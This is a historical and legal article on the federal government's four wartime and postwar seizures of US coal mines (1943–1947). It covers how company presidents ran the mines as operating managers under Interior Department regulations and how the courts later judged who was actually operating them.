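# Interior Department operation of seized coal mines, 1943–1947

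## The four seizures of the coal mines, 1943–1947

The United States government seized coal mines that strikes had closed or threatened to close four times between May 1943 and June 1947. Each time, the Secretary of the Interior asked the presidents of the mining companies to keep running the mines under the title "operating manager for the United States".

The seizures gave the government temporary control of the mines. The companies still owned or leased them, and regained control when the seizures ended. In *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, Judge Whitaker (1950) described how one seizure began. The government appointed the president of a small Tennessee company as operating manager and instructed him to keep working the mine and selling its coal.

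### Coal, the operators and the union

American bituminous, or soft, coal fueled locomotives, power stations and steel mills, while anthracite, a harder coal from eastern Pennsylvania, mostly heated homes. The Department of Justice (1947), arguing before the Supreme Court against the miners' union, put the soft-coal workforce at 400,000 and normal output at about 12.5 million tons a week. It cited a lower court's finding that bituminous coal supplied about 43 percent of the energy the country produced. It argued that sixty days without soft coal would idle more than 80 percent of the major railroads and more than 60 percent of public utilities and steel mills.

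Those figures come from a litigant and describe 1946, but coal was also short during the war. Military service and absenteeism left the mines short of men, and in 1942 the union agreed to a six-day week to make up the difference, according to a history in the trade magazine Coal Age. President Franklin Roosevelt wrote in his *Letter on Seizure of the Coal Mines* (1943) that the country was short of coal for its war needs.

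The private companies that ran the mines, called operators, varied widely. Some belonged to steel corporations, while others resembled the Pewee Coal Company, which leased about 1,465 acres of Tennessee mountain land and had opened its mine only in January 1941. They all negotiated with one union, the United Mine Workers (UMW), led by John L. Lewis. In *Government and Labor*, a thesis on the coal dispute of 1946–47, Brinley (1967) calls coal the country's most unionized industry and Lewis's control of the UMW autocratic. Lewis had helped found the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), one of the two national union federations. He gave up its presidency in 1940 and took the miners out of it in 1942, so in 1943 the UMW belonged to neither federation.

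A wage dispute could stop nearly the whole coal industry because contracts covered many companies and expired on a common date, and UMW members would not work without a contract. In peacetime the two sides could settle by agreeing on a higher wage, but during the war they could not do so freely. In July 1942 the National War Labor Board, the federal body that decided labor disputes, had adopted a formula that limited general wage increases to 15 percent above January 1941 levels. Lewis wanted more than the formula allowed and refused to put his case before the Board. *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018) recounts that this refusal led directly to the first seizure.

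### The seizures in order

By the end of April 1943, more than 73,000 soft-coal miners had stopped work, and a wider walkout was due at midnight on Friday, April 30. Roosevelt called their action a strike "against the United States Government itself" and gave the strikers until ten o'clock on Saturday morning, the Otago Daily Times reported in *American Strikers* (1943). The deadline passed, and he signed Executive Order 9340 that day, May 1. Historian Stephanie Hinnershitz puts the number of strikers that spring at nearly 500,000 in the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*.

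Coal production continued to be interrupted after the government took possession of the mines. In his *Statement on the End of the Coal Strike* (June 23, 1943), Roosevelt counted three interruptions within a short period. The first had led to the seizure, so the other two occurred while the Interior Department held the mines. Roosevelt also said that the government had prepared to draft miners who stayed away from work without just cause, and that he would ask Congress to raise the age limit for non-combat service to 65.

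The mines went back to their operators on October 12, 1943. Strikes broke out again that month, and on November 1 the government seized every mine producing more than 50 tons a day, according to *Coal Age*. Roosevelt promised in his *Statement on Seizure of the Coal Mines* (1943) that the government would open them on Wednesday morning, November 3.

The third seizure, in the spring of 1945, needed two orders. Roosevelt signed the one for bituminous coal two days before his death, and his successor, Harry Truman, signed the one for anthracite three weeks later. The fourth seizure came in peacetime, after a winter of strikes. By Brinley's figures, 1,657,000 American workers were on strike on a single day in January 1946. Most of the big industries had settled by the end of February. The bituminous contract expired on April 1 with no new one in place, the miners struck, and Truman ordered the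 seizure on May 21.

The dates and supervising bodies in the table come mostly from the National Archives' *Records of the Solid Fuels Administration for War*, a guide to the wartime coal agencies' files.

| Seizure | Executive order | Dates of possession | Secretary of the Interior | Supervising body | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9340 (May 1, 1943) | May 1 – October 12, 1943 | Harold Ickes | Ickes as head of the Solid Fuels Administration for War (SFAW); from June 29, the first Coal Mines Administration (CMA) | The President's own powers, including those of Commander in Chief |
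| Second | 9393 (November 1, 1943) | November 1, 1943 – June 21, 1944 | Harold Ickes | Second CMA | The same powers, and "particularly" the War Labor Disputes Act |
| Third | 9536 (April 10, 1945), bituminous; 9548 (May 3, 1945), anthracite | April 10 – June 22, 1945, with some mines returned earlier | Harold Ickes | SFAW employees, under the name Coal Mines Operations | Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, section 9, as amended by the War Labor Disputes Act |
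| Fourth | 9728 (May 21, 1946), bituminous | May 22, 1946 – June 30, 1947 | Julius Krug | Coal Mines Administration, Navy (CMAN) | The same section, as amended |

Ickes served as Secretary from March 1933 until he resigned in February 1946. Krug, who had headed the War Production Board, succeeded him in March 1946 and stayed until December 1949. He had been in office about two months when he took charge of the mines.

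For 1945, the National Archives guide gives the dates May 3 to June 22. May 3 is the date of the anthracite order, so the range seems to describe the anthracite seizure, or perhaps the period when the office that supervised it operated. The soft coal seizure began on April 10. In a later *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, the United States Court of Claims found that the government held the Pewee mine from April 10 to June 13, nine days before the guide's final date.

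Between the second and third seizures, the government also took over individual companies. The Monthly Catalog (1944) of government publications lists an order of August 23, 1944, for the Philadelphia and Reading Coal and Iron Company. Eight days later, in *Executive Order 9474* (1944), Roosevelt named two more Pennsylvania companies, Ford Collieries and Rochester and Pittsburgh Coal. *Executive Order 9478* (1944), of September 6, covered mines of nine companies in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, including one belonging to the Republic Iron and Steel Corporation. The Monthly Catalog lists a further order on September 12. These orders relied on the same section of law as the third and fourth seizures and also left company managers in place. Historians don't include them in the four seizures because they applied only to the companies Roosevelt named.

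### The first order and the War Labor Disputes Act

When Roosevelt signed the first order, Congress had not yet authorized him to seize mines because of a strike. The closest statute, section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 (the draft law), let the President take possession of a plant if its owner failed to comply with the section's requirements, but it did not cover a strike by a union.

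So Roosevelt relied on the powers of his own office. He had threatened to use his powers as Commander in Chief against the strikers, and on May 1 he did so. *Firm Action*, a cable report of that day in the Papers Past newspaper archive, reported that he had instructed Ickes to take immediate possession of all coal mines where strikes were in progress or threatened, protect the employees who went back to work, and use the army to do it.

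Eight weeks later, on June 25, 1943, Roosevelt vetoed the War Labor Disputes Act, partly because he thought it would stimulate labor unrest, and both houses overrode him the same day. The Act extended the President's seizure power under section 9 to any plant, mine or facility that could produce articles useful to the war effort (U.S. Congress, 1943). Before using the power, the President had to investigate and then proclaim that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted operations, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep the facility running. The Act also made it a crime to instigate, direct or finance a strike at a mine in government possession, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine, but miners who merely stopped work committed no offense.

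The first seizure may have been unlawful before June 25, 1943. The best-known judicial reasoning on the point is Justice William O. Douglas's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the case in which the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Douglas argued that only the branch of government able to pay for a seizure can authorize one, so a seizure by the President would be unlawful until Congress ratified it. By that test, Ickes held the mines without lawful authority for most of May and June 1943. Congress arguably ratified the seizure through the Act, whose rule on returning property covers any mine that "has been or is hereafter so taken". The coal mines were the obvious case of property already taken. However, Douglas did not apply his argument to the 1943 order, and his was one of several opinions in the case.

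In the later orders, the presidents gradually conformed to the statute. In *Executive Order 9393* (1943), Roosevelt cited the Act but kept his own preamble about stoppages and the needs of a nation at war. In *Executive Order 9548*, Truman followed the statutory formula, beginning with the words "I find and proclaim". By May 1946 the formula had become awkward, because the Act allowed seizure only for the war effort and Japan had surrendered the previous summer. The Act remained in force because no President had yet proclaimed the end of hostilities. In *Executive Order 9728*, Truman (1946) therefore declared that the war effort required the coal, and added that the national economy could not do without it during the transition from war to peace.

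### The sixty-day rule and the thirteen-month seizure

The Act required the government to return a mine to its owners as soon as practicable, and no later than sixty days after the mine regained the "productive efficiency" it had before the seizure.

The sixty-day limit was loose because it ran from the recovery of productive efficiency, not from the seizure. Congress did not define productive efficiency by tonnage, output per man or any other measure, and it named no outside body to decide when a mine had reached it. In practice the Secretary of the Interior decided. Roosevelt made this explicit in the company orders of 1944, under which the sixty days began when the Secretary "determines" that efficiency had returned.

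Only the third of the four seizures lasted close to two months. The government held the Pewee mine for 65 days in 1945, about the length the rule would produce if output recovered within a week. The first seizure lasted more than five months and the second nearly eight.

In the fourth seizure, the government released some mines quickly, as of June 3, 1946, but later took back those of at least one company. On July 19, Truman ordered the Secretary of the Interior to repossess the Carter Coal Company's mines in McDowell County, West Virginia. Most of the industry stayed in government hands throughout. Chief Justice Fred Vinson noted in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) that the United States still held most of the country's bituminous mines in October 1946.

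Although production had recovered, Krug probably kept the mines past sixty days because the dispute had not ended. The miners had gone back to work under the Krug-Lewis Agreement of May 29, 1946, a contract with the government that applied only while it held the mines. If Krug had returned the mines after sixty days, the operators would have had no union contract and would very likely have faced a new strike. The miners struck again in late 1946, against the government itself, and that strike gave officials a new reason to say that normal production had not been restored.

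The Act also barred any new seizure once the President proclaimed the end of hostilities, and it ended the authority to operate seized mines six months after that proclamation. Truman issued the proclamation on December 31, 1946. After that, he could not seize a returned mine again, as he had with Carter Coal. Justia's 2010 text of the U.S. Code confirms that the Act lapsed six months after the proclamation, which puts its expiry at June 30, 1947. Hinnershitz places the expiry in the fall of 1945, but that cannot be right, because Truman relied on the Act in May 1946. On May 6, 1947, Truman ordered the SFAW abolished as of June 30, the day the government gave up the last of the mines.

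## What the orders left to managers and what they kept for officials

In each seizure order, the President put the Secretary of the Interior in control of the mines and told him to leave the companies' managers at work. In paragraph 6 of Executive Order 9728, Truman told Krug to let the managements carry on "to the maximum degree possible consistent with the aims of this order." Ickes and Krug set out the rest of the arrangement, from the managers' title to their bookkeeping, in their own orders and regulations.

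### From the President to the mine office

Two other paragraphs of Executive Order 9728 allowed the Secretary to run a seized mine through its own president. Paragraph 1 let him take the mines, along with any funds, equipment and other assets he thought necessary, and either operate them or "arrange for the operation" of them. Paragraph 4 let him act through private persons of his choosing.

Paragraph 6 only loosely limited how far the Secretary could displace the managers. It gave the managers no procedure for enforcing his duty, and he decided what the aims of the order required. Roosevelt had used nearly the same sentence in November 1943 and April 1945, so the wording stayed nearly the same through a change of President, a change of Secretary and the end of the war.

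Truman's order gave the managers no part in setting labor terms. Paragraph 2 kept the terms of employment as they were when the government took possession. Paragraph 3 allowed Krug to negotiate with the miners' representatives and then apply for new terms to the National Wage Stabilization Board, the federal body that reviewed wage changes after the war. Paragraph 7 required him to maintain customary working conditions and grievance procedures and to recognize the miners' right to bargain collectively.

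The Secretary then issued his own order. Ickes used Order No. 1888 for the second seizure and Order No. 2044 for the third, and Krug used Order No. 2200 for the fourth. The texts, which the United States Court of Claims reprinted in its 1958 decision on the Pewee Coal Company, are almost identical. The Secretary took possession of all the mines on an attached list and placed them under the Interior Department's regulations for seized mines. He designated the president of each listed company (or its chief executive, if it had no president) as operating manager for the United States and directed that person "to do all things necessary and appropriate" to run the mines and produce, distribute and sell their coal.

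A company president could decline appointment as manager within ten days, and if he said nothing, he was taken to have accepted. In a follow-up letter, Ickes appealed to each president as "a loyal and patriotic American" and asked him to keep the existing management as far as practicable and to encourage the miners to return to work. The president also had to fly the American flag at the mine and post a notice of government possession. Ickes designated whoever held the top post at each company, so he could appoint managers for the whole list at once without choosing them individually.

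In practice the managers dealt with officials below the Secretary. In Order No. 1847 of July 27, 1943, Ickes let the Coal Mines Administrator and his deputy use all of the Secretary's powers over the mines, and their actions had the same legal effect as his own. Below them were regional managers, usually the heads of Interior's existing field offices for bituminous coal. An instruction could pass from the Administrator to a regional manager and then to the company president, whose reports went back the same way.

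In 1946 Krug was Coal Mines Administrator as well as Secretary. He signed the Krug-Lewis Agreement as Administrator, as Mary van Kleeck notes in her introduction to Wieck's *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (1947), a collection of documents on the dispute. He named Vice Admiral Ben Moreell of the Navy his deputy and told the company presidents that Moreell had "full authority to act on my behalf."

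That delegation covered even the decision to give mines back. Moreell's office, two levels below the President, made the early releases of June 1946 through order CMAN T-4, according to the recitals in the Truman Library's *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*. The order raised doubts about whether the government still held the Carter Coal Company's mines under Truman's seizure, so he had to order their repossession in July.

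### What the regulations required of a manager

Ickes issued the Regulations for the Operation of Coal Mines under Government Control during the first seizure, and he and Krug reused them in the later ones. The Court of Claims found only minor changes in the version that applied in 1946 and 1947, none of which mattered to the case before it.

In section 801.4, Ickes stated that the purpose of government possession was full production of coal for the war. Anyone affected by a regulation that interfered with that purpose was to apply promptly for a waiver. Under section 801.5, the government would control operations only as far as maximum production required, and a cooperative company would continue "in the regular course of business as a going enterprise," subject to officials' directions.

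Under section 801.16, the operating manager had to obey the Administrator's orders, but he remained the company's agent and employee in anything he could have done for it before the seizure.

The company's internal limits on a manager's authority also remained in force. A president who needed his board's consent to sign a large contract, for example, still needed it after the seizure, even though he now held a federal title. If the board refused, he reported the refusal to the regional manager, who passed the report to the Administrator, and the president could go ahead only if the Administrator directed him to.

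Ickes left the mines' finances with the companies. Under section 801.22, the manager paid the mine's bills from company funds and borrowed from the company's usual lenders. Under section 801.17, the mine's earnings and debts were not for the government's account unless the Administrator specifically ordered it in writing. The companies kept paying federal, state and local taxes, and anyone with a claim against them could still sue. The manager could not sue or accept legal papers on behalf of the United States without the Administrator's specific direction.

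The manager also had to keep the accounts for the period of government possession separate, or easy to separate, from earlier ones. He sent the regional manager a statement listing the property in his charge, which the Administrator could correct. The corrected list was meant to guide the manager and anyone who replaced him.

Federal limits on a manager's spending applied only if the company had not signed an agreement confirming that it alone was financially responsible for its operations. Section 801.25 let a company sign this agreement while reserving the right to claim damages caused by a specific government order. Without an agreement, section 801.26 required the manager to give the Administrator ten days' notice before paying a dividend, making a major extraordinary disbursement or taking on debt outside the normal course of business. The manager could proceed only after the Administrator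 told him he had no objection.

The notice had to explain how the payment would affect the working capital the company needed for maximum production. Officials wanted to keep a company from spending the cash it needed to run its mine. Signing the agreement removed the restriction, so officials probably also wanted to watch the spending of companies that might later claim money from the government.

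Companies faced a similar choice when the Administrator returned their mines. He expected each company to sign one of two documents within ten days. Both ratified everything the operating manager had done and gave up claims against the government, but the second reserved a claim for damage resulting directly from a specific order. If a company signed neither, the Administrator could assume that it considered the mine to have been operated for the government's account the whole time. The company and its manager then had to account for the proceeds, with comparative balance sheets, a profit-and-loss statement, a physical inventory, a cost and tonnage statement and four further schedules.

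Under the orders, the Administrator could end any manager's appointment at his discretion by giving notice. If a manager disobeyed orders, or his company refused to respect his actions, the regional manager reported whether removal was desirable and could recommend a substitute. The company could also ask the Administrator to replace the manager with another of its officers or employees. An outsider could take over only if officials could not get the company's prompt and effective cooperation.

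### Six decisions at the Pewee mine

Frank Garland, president of the Pewee Coal Company, served as operating manager in the second, third and fourth seizures. He owned 30 percent of the stock and, with the other stockholders' consent, had complete charge of the company. His letters to Washington in November 1943 show which decisions he could make and which he had to refer to federal officials. The table applies the rules to six ordinary decisions at his mine.

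| Decision | Who decided | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a machine | Garland, with company money; the Administrator could object to a major, extraordinary purchase | Regulations, sections 801.22 and 801.26 |
| Selling coal | Garland, within federal price ceilings | Order No. 1888; sections 801.17 and 801.24 |
| Hiring a foreman | Garland | Section 801.17 |
| Changing a wage | The Secretary, with the approval of a federal wage board | Executive Order 9393; later Executive Order 9728, paragraphs 2 and 3 |
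| Fining a striker | Garland collected the fine; the Deputy Administrator decided which strikes it covered | Labor agreements, as applied by the instructions of November 20, 1943 |
| Stopping unsafe work | Garland, subject to federal and state law; from mid-1946, federal inspectors and a miners' committee as well | Sections 801.17 and 801.24; Krug-Lewis Agreement |

A new machine would have mattered a good deal at Pewee. The company lost money every year through 1949, and the court found that inadequate equipment and poor management were the main causes. Pewee never signed the agreement accepting sole financial responsibility, so the ten-day rule applied to it. Garland could replace a worn part as a routine expense, but a large new machine might well have counted as a major disbursement "of an extraordinary nature." Ickes set no dollar threshold in that section.

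Under section 801.17, Pewee's mine ran at the company's expense unless the Administrator ordered otherwise in writing. Garland misunderstood this when he wrote to Ickes on November 26, 1943. He said he was running the mine "for the account of the Federal Government" and asked for about $5,000 by December 1 to cover the payroll and supplies. He warned that prudent business practice would mean closing the mine until federal price ceilings rose. The government sent no money and took no other action on the letter.

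Garland had more freedom in selling coal, although he could not charge more than the ceiling price. Section 801.17 let a manager act through the company's customary channels. At Pewee these included the Garland Coal Company, a sales agent whose president was also Garland. By November 1944 Pewee owed that firm $40,779.61 in commissions. The court did not break the debt down by date, so some of it may have come from sales outside the periods of possession. Still, the regulations the court reprinted did not require a manager to give up such an interest.

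Section 801.17 left the "ordinary duties of management" to the company's president, so he could hire a foreman without federal approval. The foreman would have had to follow the Administrator's orders, like every other employee of the mine, but he worked for Pewee. Pewee's local superintendent, J. M. Patteson, stayed in his post and continued to advise Garland.

Officials kept control of wages. In Executive Order 9393, Roosevelt directed Ickes to offer the union a contract that followed a recent National War Labor Board opinion and then to seek the Board's approval. Ickes and the UMW reached a memorandum of agreement on November 3, 1943. It paid each miner a special rate for an assumed 45 minutes of underground travel per shift. Garland objected that travel took only about 20 minutes in one seam and none in another, and his men refused to dig coal during the remaining minutes at two-thirds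 pay. He proposed an eight-hour productive shift with overtime after 40 hours a week, which he said would spare him "a staff of certified accountants." The government did not respond to his proposal.

Officials settled even very small points of pay. In January 1944 the Deputy Administrator sent every bituminous operating manager a set of binding interpretations. If a breakdown ended a shift within two hours, the company still had to pay an underground day-wage miner for two hours plus 45 minutes of travel. If a miner paid by the ton chose to sell his tools, the company had to buy them for one cent per ton he had mined between April 1 and November 3, with a minimum of three dollars.

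Managers could fine strikers, but officials decided which strikes they could fine them for. Garland wanted to fine his miners a dollar a day for striking from November 1 to about November 10, as he believed their contract allowed, and he wrote to Ickes for instructions. Nearly four weeks later, the Deputy Administrator replied that the company must not fine anyone for strikes that took place before it received the department's instructions of November 20, but must enforce the penalties strictly after that date. Ickes had only just settled the strike, so the Deputy probably wanted to avoid reopening it. In January he ordered companies to refund fines for strikes that management had provoked by laying men off during the week and working them on Sunday.

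For most of the period, managers decided whether to stop unsafe work, because federal mine inspectors could only make recommendations. The Coal Mines Administration changed that when it adopted the Federal Mine Safety Code for the mines it held, in a notice listed in the Federal Register (1946) of July 27. Under the Krug-Lewis Agreement, federal inspectors could temporarily close a mine they considered imminently dangerous, according to Westfield (1962), in *IC 8133 Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61*. A committee of miners could also require the manager to remove men from an area the committee believed was immediately dangerous.

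### Oath, pay and the Treasury

Garland does not seem to have taken an oath before he started work for the United States. The orders and regulations that the Court of Claims reprinted did not require one. Ickes enclosed a form for each president to sign and return at once, but Garland ignored it until the Deputy Administrator wrote to him again on December 1. By then he had been operating manager for a month, so signing the form, whatever it contained, was not a condition of taking up the post.

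As far as the regulations show, the managers did not draw federal pay either. Under section 801.15, a company officer served as operating manager "while continuing to serve as an officer and employee of the mining company," and under section 801.16 the designation did not make him a federal officer or employee for purposes of the personnel statutes. Pewee was responsible for Garland's salary, and in November 1944 it owed him $8,551.20 in back salary. He and several other creditors gave up their claims in exchange for whatever Pewee might recover from the government over the first seizure.

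A manager could not commit government money either, unless the Administrator specifically directed him to. If Garland ordered mining supplies and Pewee failed to pay, the supplier could sue Pewee but could not collect from the United States merely because Garland had signed as "Operating Manager for the United States." Section 801.17 let managers use that title where convenient, but the title gave them no implied power to bind the government.

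The government relied on its control of the mines when that helped its case. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), a Supreme Court majority upheld an order against a strike called while the government was operating the mines, even though the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 generally barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in labor disputes. Vinson, writing for the Court, described the United States as "in possession of, and operating" most of the soft-coal mines. The government was thus the operator for the purpose of stopping a strike, although its own regulations left the operating costs with the companies.

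### Whether the managers were officers of the United States

The lack of an oath and a federal salary does not settle whether the managers were "Officers of the United States" under the Constitution. The Appointments Clause in Article II has the President appoint such officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may by law let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers, who work under the direction of other officers below the President. Article VI requires all executive officers to take an oath. If Garland was an officer, the missing oath would have been a defect in his service, not proof that the Clause did not apply to him.

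The present test comes from two Supreme Court cases decided long after the mines went back to their owners. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had appointed most of the voting members. The Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer and must be appointed as the Clause provides. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court applied this rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges, whom the agency's staff had selected. It held that the judges were officers because they held a continuing position established by law and exercised significant authority in taking testimony, ruling on evidence and issuing decisions that could become final.

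The rule that an officer must hold a continuing position predates the coal seizures. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Supreme Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him was not an officer, because his duties were occasional and intermittent.

The operating managers arguably meet this test. Their work was continuous. In the fourth seizure, a manager ran his mine for the United States every day for up to thirteen months. The position also went with a company's presidency rather than with a particular person, and Ickes's regulations provided for successors. That the position was temporary need not count against it, since in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court treated an independent counsel as an inferior officer even though her post would end with her investigation.

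A cabinet secretary had directed the manager to run property in federal possession, in an industry on which the war effort depended. If the Administrator directed it, the manager could take a step that his own board had forbidden. That power came from the United States, not from his private job as company president.

The opposing argument is that the managers' authority was not "significant." As president of Pewee, Garland could already do nearly everything he did as operating manager. He hired, bought and sold on the company's behalf and with its money. He could not make rules for outsiders, decide legal disputes, spend public funds or sue in the government's name. By contrast, the election commissioners could issue rules and enforce the law, and the SEC's judges could rule against private parties. A manager who overrode his board was carrying out the Administrator's decision. Garland also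 had to ask Washington whether he could collect fines of a dollar a day at Pewee.

It is also doubtful that the position was established by law. Congress had created the judgeships in *Lucia* by statute, but the operating managers held their title under departmental orders and regulations. A company could ask for a different manager, and the post ended when the government returned the mine. A man could become an operating manager by not answering a letter for ten days, and the drafters of the Appointments Clause are unlikely to have had such a federal office in mind.

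A court applying the current test would probably find that an ordinary company president was not an officer, because the designation added so little to the powers he already had. The answer is less clear for an outsider whom the Administrator put in charge of an uncooperative company. He would have no private authority over the mine, so everything he did there, including routine hiring and spending, would rest on federal power.

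The method of appointment would then matter more as well. Ickes and Krug were heads of departments, so they could have appointed inferior officers if Congress had given them that power. They signed the orders designating the company presidents. Under section 801.15, however, the Administrator appointed substitutes, and he could act through his deputy. If a substitute was an officer and Moreell alone had appointed him, the appointment would have had much the same defect as those in *Lucia*, where staff had made a choice that belonged to the Commission. Krug could have avoided the problem by signing such appointments himself, if Congress had authorized him to make them.

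The Pewee cases were about compensation, so they did not test any of these arrangements. The mining companies had little reason to challenge the appointment of their own presidents as managers, since the likely alternative was a manager they had not chosen.

### The steel mills in 1952

Truman used the same arrangement when he seized most of the nation's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike. Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer took possession and called on the steel companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States under his regulations and directions. Executive Order 10340 provided that the managements would continue their functions, including collecting and spending money in their companies' names, except where Sawyer decided otherwise. Like Krug, Sawyer could take a decision away from a manager whenever he chose.

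The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown* the Supreme Court ruled against Sawyer by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. The War Labor Disputes Act had expired five years earlier, and Black held that the President's powers as Commander in Chief did not extend to taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production.

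Black described the appointment of the company presidents in his account of the facts and did not object to it. This is only weak evidence that the practice was valid, because the companies were challenging the whole seizure and he did not need to consider how Sawyer had staffed it. Still, *Youngstown* did not rule against the operating-manager arrangement itself. The steel presidents lost their federal titles because Truman had no authority to delegate to Sawyer, who therefore had none to give them.

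## Four accounts of who ran the mines

While the government held the mines in 1946 and 1947, people disagreed about who was running them. Mary van Kleeck, who studied labor relations, thought the owners were, while the Supreme Court held that the government was. The operators complained that officials were conceding terms to the union without consulting them, and the union argued that a government in possession of the mines was responsible for what happened there. These statements all date from the fourth seizure, so they describe Krug's administration better than Ickes's.

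### The owners went on running the mines

Van Kleeck directed the Department of Industrial Studies at the Russell Sage Foundation, which had followed the coal industry since 1919. She finished her introduction to Wieck's collection on June 3, 1947, four weeks before the government gave up the mines. In her view the seizure was a device that let the government make a contract with the union while the operators carried on as managers and owners "with their full prerogatives," apart from certain terms of employment. She did not consider it nationalization, or even federal regulation or management. She wrote that the federal administrator had become "a kind of chief personnel manager for the industry as a whole," and that the owners still made policy in the background.

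A personnel manager settles pay, hours and grievances but does not decide which seam to work, what equipment to buy or where to sell the coal. Ickes's regulations gave the Interior Department roughly this role, since they left those decisions, and responsibility for the bills, with the companies.

Van Kleeck also argued that because the seizure was temporary, the government could not permanently change the terms of employment, and the operators and the union would have to agree on their own contract once the government returned the mines. The owners' views on what they would accept afterward therefore still mattered, whatever Krug signed. She thought the seizures had made both sides feel less responsible for reaching that agreement.

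Krug provided some of the best evidence for her view. When Lewis presented new wage demands in November 1946, Krug replied that they were too fundamental for the government to settle, because it was "only the interim custodian of these properties." He told Lewis to take them to the mine owners, whereas an employer would usually discuss pay with his workers himself. If the two sides had no agreement by January 16, 1947, the government would return the mines anyway. The operators had already accepted this plan when Krug put it to Lewis.

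Still, "full prerogatives" is too strong. Under the Krug-Lewis Agreement, every operating manager had to pay five cents per ton of coal mined into a welfare fund. He also had to remove men from danger when the miners' safety committee told him to, unless the Administrator had limited the committee's authority. A company's personnel manager could not impose either rule over the owners' objections. Van Kleeck noted that safety and the welfare fund were among the main issues on which the spring negotiations had failed, so her exception for terms of employment covered much of what the owners had been fighting about.

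### The government was the operator

The Supreme Court had to decide who was operating the mines because the Norris-LaGuardia Act limited labor injunctions. The union and Lewis had let a strike go ahead in November 1946 despite a court order, and they argued that the Act had deprived the court of power to issue it. Vinson accepted that Congress had meant to stop the government from obtaining injunctions in purely private labor disputes, as the government had done in the railway strikes of 1894 and 1922. But he held that the Act did not cover disputes between the government and its own employees. On his reasoning, the injunction could stand only if the miners counted as government employees while the government held the mines.

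The union's lawyers argued that the government did not run the mines. They pointed out that the private managers had stayed on with much the same functions and authority, and that the regulations left the mines' finances with the companies.

Vinson relied most heavily on the labor contract. Only the government and the union had signed the Krug-Lewis Agreement, and the operators were not parties to any of its later modifications. It dealt with wages, vacations, grievances and safety, which employers and unions normally settle. The operators had vigorously opposed many of its provisions and still had not approved them. Vinson concluded that the government had "substituted itself for the private employer" in these matters.

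Vinson also cited Lewis's own words. In a letter of November 15, 1946, Lewis had refused to negotiate with the operators because they were "strangers to the Krug-Lewis Agreement." He had described the miners as 400,000 men "who now serve the Government of the United States." The union had a rule that members would not work without a contract, and it had treated the agreement as satisfying that rule. Vinson reasoned that the union, after dealing with the government as the miners' employer for six months, was in a weak position to deny that the government was their employer.

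Vinson did not dispute that the private managers were still running the mines from day to day, but reasoned that the government had "retained ultimate control" because the Administrator could remove any of them at his discretion. He gave the financial rules little weight because they divided powers and obligations between the government and the companies and, in his view, had little bearing on the relation between the government and the miners. He expressly left open whether those rules were valid.

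Finally, Vinson looked at what Congress had intended in the War Labor Disputes Act, pointing to its criminal penalties and its procedure for changing wages at a seized mine. Senator Tom Connally, the bill's Senate sponsor, had said that a seized plant would be as much a government plant as if the government owned it outright. Vinson adopted nearly the same position for purposes of production and operation.

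None of these facts concerned the mining of coal. Vinson cited no order from Krug or Moreell telling a manager where to dig, how to ventilate a tunnel or how many men to put on a shift. He didn't need to, because he was deciding which party the miners faced in a labor dispute. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court decision, a summary printed ahead of the opinions, accordingly limits the holding that the miners were government employees to "the purpose of this case." Section 23 of Krug's regulations treated everyone at the mines as called upon to serve the government, but denied that this made them federal employees under the personnel statutes.

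Justices Black and Douglas went further than Vinson. They had "no doubt" that the miners had become government employees, because officials could take back and exercise any control they had delegated to the managers. But if the government was running the mines for the owners' benefit, they wrote, an injunction would help private employers, which the Norris-LaGuardia Act prohibited. They voted to uphold the injunction only because they believed the government was operating the mines for its own account. They acknowledged that the regulations seemed to provide the opposite, but relied on the seizure statutes, which required the government to pay fair compensation for a plant it used, much as a tenant pays rent.

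Vinson needed the votes of both Black and Douglas to form a majority for treating the government as operator. Both assumed that the government bore the mines' profits and losses, a point Vinson had declined to rely on. If either had taken the regulations at face value, the Court would have held by five votes to four that the Act barred the injunction.

### How Murphy and Frankfurter read the same facts

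Murphy thought the seizure was irrelevant because the Norris-LaGuardia Act applied to cases that grew out of labor disputes, and this one had begun as a dispute between the miners and the coal companies. Truman had stated in his order that he was seizing the mines because of strikes. The government had then refused to negotiate over the union's new demands and insisted that the union take them to the owners. Murphy concluded that the miners were still private employees under a "temporary gloss of Government possession and operation," and were nothing like the staff of a federal department.

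Murphy also warned that, under the decision, a future government could seize a business at its owners' request whenever a strike threatened, obtain an injunction against its supposed employees and hand the business back once the strike had collapsed. He wrote that this was essentially what had happened in 1946, but the comparison is poor. The seizure had first given the miners a contract that the operators had refused to sign, and the government still held most of the mines when he wrote. But his warning doesn't depend on the comparison, because nothing in Vinson's reasoning required the government to give the workers anything.

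Frankfurter took more interest in what the seizure had changed. He conceded that the government was "running" the mines in the colloquial sense, but not as the owners had run them the day before. He called the miners' relation to the government "a hybrid one," between that of workers in an unseized plant and that of clerks at the Treasury. When Congress was considering an earlier version of the seizure law, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson had compared the government to a receiver, a person whom a court appoints to run a troubled business temporarily. Frankfurter thought the comparison apt. A receiver may have full legal charge of a railroad without owning it, and Frankfurter doubted that anyone familiar with the Norris-LaGuardia Act would think it allowed injunctions against the railroad's workers.

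Frankfurter agreed that the government stood in the employer's place on wages, but he thought it could be the employer for one purpose without being the employer for every purpose. He also quoted Senator Connally, who had said at the earlier hearings that the private employer "will continue to operate" a seized plant under government supervision. Connally seems to have believed both that the plant would temporarily belong to the government and that its owner would go on running it.

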